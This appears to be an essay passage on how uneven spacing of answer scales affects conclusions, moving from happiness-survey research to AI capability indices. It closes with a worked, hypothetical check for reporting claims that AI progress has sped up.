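Bond and Lang (2018), in a companion paper with the same title, judge whether a value of c is extreme by comparing the resulting distribution of happiness with the distribution of income in the United States. With a standard deviation of 1, happiness becomes as skewed as income when c is about 1.29, so 0.95 is milder. At 1.29, each step of one standard deviation is 3.6 times as large as the one below it, so the step from one to two standard deviations above the mean is 48 times as large as the step from two standard deviations below the mean to one below. Steps this unequal are normal for incomes, but it is less clear that they make sense for happiness.

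The companion paper re-examines nine well-known findings. One is that a percentage point of unemployment lowers life satisfaction in Europe about 1.7 times as much as a point of inflation. Stretching the top of the scale with a c of just 0.375 makes the two effects equal. Another is that average happiness in the United States has not risen with income. Stretching the bottom of the scale makes this relation positive when c exceeds 0.68, but it becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only when c reaches 2.25, where happiness is more skewed than income.

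These two reversals require stretching opposite ends of the scale. If Americans and Europeans use similar scales, no single respacing from this family can produce both. A critic who can choose a new spacing for every finding can overturn far more findings than one who must keep the same spacing throughout. Likewise, someone who uses the concave scale to argue that AI progress has been steady also has to defend its forecast of an infinite ECI score.

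### How uneven are people's scales?

In *How threatening are transformations of reported happiness to subjective wellbeing research*, Kaiser and Vendrik reply that Bond and Lang's reversals would require people to answer in an implausible way that contradicts earlier research. Using German survey data, they find reversals impossible or implausible for almost all variables of interest.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested whether satisfaction scores predict behaviour, using surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for decades. People who gave low scores for their home, partner, job or health were more likely to move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital in the following year. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single score predicted the action better than a set of variables such as income, education and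 marital status, though often by a small margin.

The chance of leaving also fell in nearly a straight line as satisfaction rose. This is good evidence that the answers contain real information, but weaker evidence that they are evenly spaced. If the chance of leaving rises from 5% to 10%, the increase in percentage points is the same as from 20% to 25%, but the odds rise by 111% in the first case and 33% in the second.

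*Measuring the Unmeasurable* contains the most direct evidence. Its researchers asked 1,127 American and British adults to place the answers 0 to 10 on a line, using sliders, so that the distances matched what they had meant. The researchers then calculated an unevenness score for each person:

unevenness = standard deviation of the gaps between answers ÷ largest possible standard deviation

The score is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. The average score was between 0.15 and 0.20, and almost nobody scored above 0.5. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.2 still allows considerable variation, since the standard deviation of the gaps is 60% of the average gap.

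With this benchmark, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* re-examines more than 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and reports the least uneven respacing that would reverse each estimate's sign. About 60% of the estimates change sign under some respacing, but only about 25% do so if the unevenness stays within the usual range. Hardly any of the papers' main estimates that were significant at the 5% level change sign within that range.

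Comparisons of size were much more sensitive to rescaling. If answers are assumed to be evenly spaced, losing one's job lowers satisfaction by about 2.5 times as much as a one-unit rise in log income raises it. Within the usual range of unevenness, the average ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 5. Claims that AI progress has doubled in speed are also about a ratio, so the encouraging results for signs do not apply to them.

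The benchmark of 0.15 to 0.20 for the unevenness score does not carry over from surveys to AI indices. Researchers can ask people how far apart they meant a 6 and a 7 to be, but they have no comparable way to find the distance between two ECI scores. The unevenness score also depends on the number of steps in the scale. The range of plausible rescalings for an AI index therefore has to come from other statistical models that fit the results about as well, and from outcomes outside the index.

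### What AI researchers have tried

Apparently no one has published a search for the smallest change in the spacing of an AI index's units that would reverse a trend. The closest attempts changed the model behind the index. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a clipped straight line and compared the fit, and Lewis measured how much steeper newer benchmarks are. The refit of Epoch AI's records on the convex and concave scales covered only two spacings, which is too few to establish a range.

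Researchers have tied scores to outcomes more often. Ho and colleagues converted capability into time horizon, and the AI Futures Project converted ECI points into revenue. But nobody yet has records of what a model with an ECI score of 190 can do, whereas Bond and Lang had records of how long the children eventually stayed in school.

Methods based on order are the most established. Epoch AI, CAISI, AISI and Raschka all use them to measure lags in months.

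### A check before publishing

An analyst can combine these methods in a short check. Suppose the record on an index was 100 at the start, 116 after two years and 140 after four. A rival reached 116 points seven months after the leader did. The analyst wants to report that progress became 1.5 times as fast, rising from 8 to 12 points a year, and that the record will reach 164 in two more years. A company also wants to know whether the pace has doubled, because its safety policy requires stricter safeguards if it has.

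1. Separate the claims that need only order. The seven-month lag is one of them, so the analyst can publish it without checking the spacing.

2. Settle on a plausible range of spacings before looking at what they do to the results. The analyst refits the benchmark data with several link functions and different sets of linking benchmarks, keeping the versions that predict left-out scores about as well as the original. Suppose that, in these versions, each point is worth between 1.5% less and 1.5% more than the one below it.

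3. Find the mildest respacing that would change each conclusion. The speed-up disappears if later points are worth a third less on average, which happens if each point is worth about 2% less than the one below. The pace has doubled if each point is worth about 1.4% more. Only the second figure lies inside the plausible range.

4. Recalculate the results at both ends of the range, as in the table below. The forecast assumes that the average pace of the last two years continues on the chosen scale.

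| | Each point worth 1.5% less | Published spacing | Each point worth 1.5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later pace divided by earlier pace | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Years until the record reaches 164 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Rival's lag at 116 | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |

5. Add the ordinary uncertainty in the scores. Suppose resampling the benchmarks gives a slope ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 on the published spacing. Applying the plausible respacings to both ends widens this to about 0.9 to 2.6. Neither source of uncertainty removes the speed-up on its own, but together they can.

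6. Compare the result with an outcome. Suppose models scoring 100, 116 and 140 can complete $10,000, $20,000 and $32,000 worth of work from a fixed list of jobs. The gain was $10,000 in the first two years and $12,000 in the next two, so progress became 1.2 times as fast in dollars. In percentage terms it slowed, from 100% to 60%. The analyst should report the dollar amounts themselves, so that readers can decide which comparison matters to them.

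The analyst can then report that the index rose 1.5 times as fast, that capability probably sped up too but may not have, and that the record might reach 164 in 1.4 to 2.9 years. That range does not allow for changes in the underlying pace. For the company, the evidence neither establishes a doubling nor rules one out, so its policy should specify in advance whether a doubling has to be likely or merely plausible before the stricter safeguards apply.
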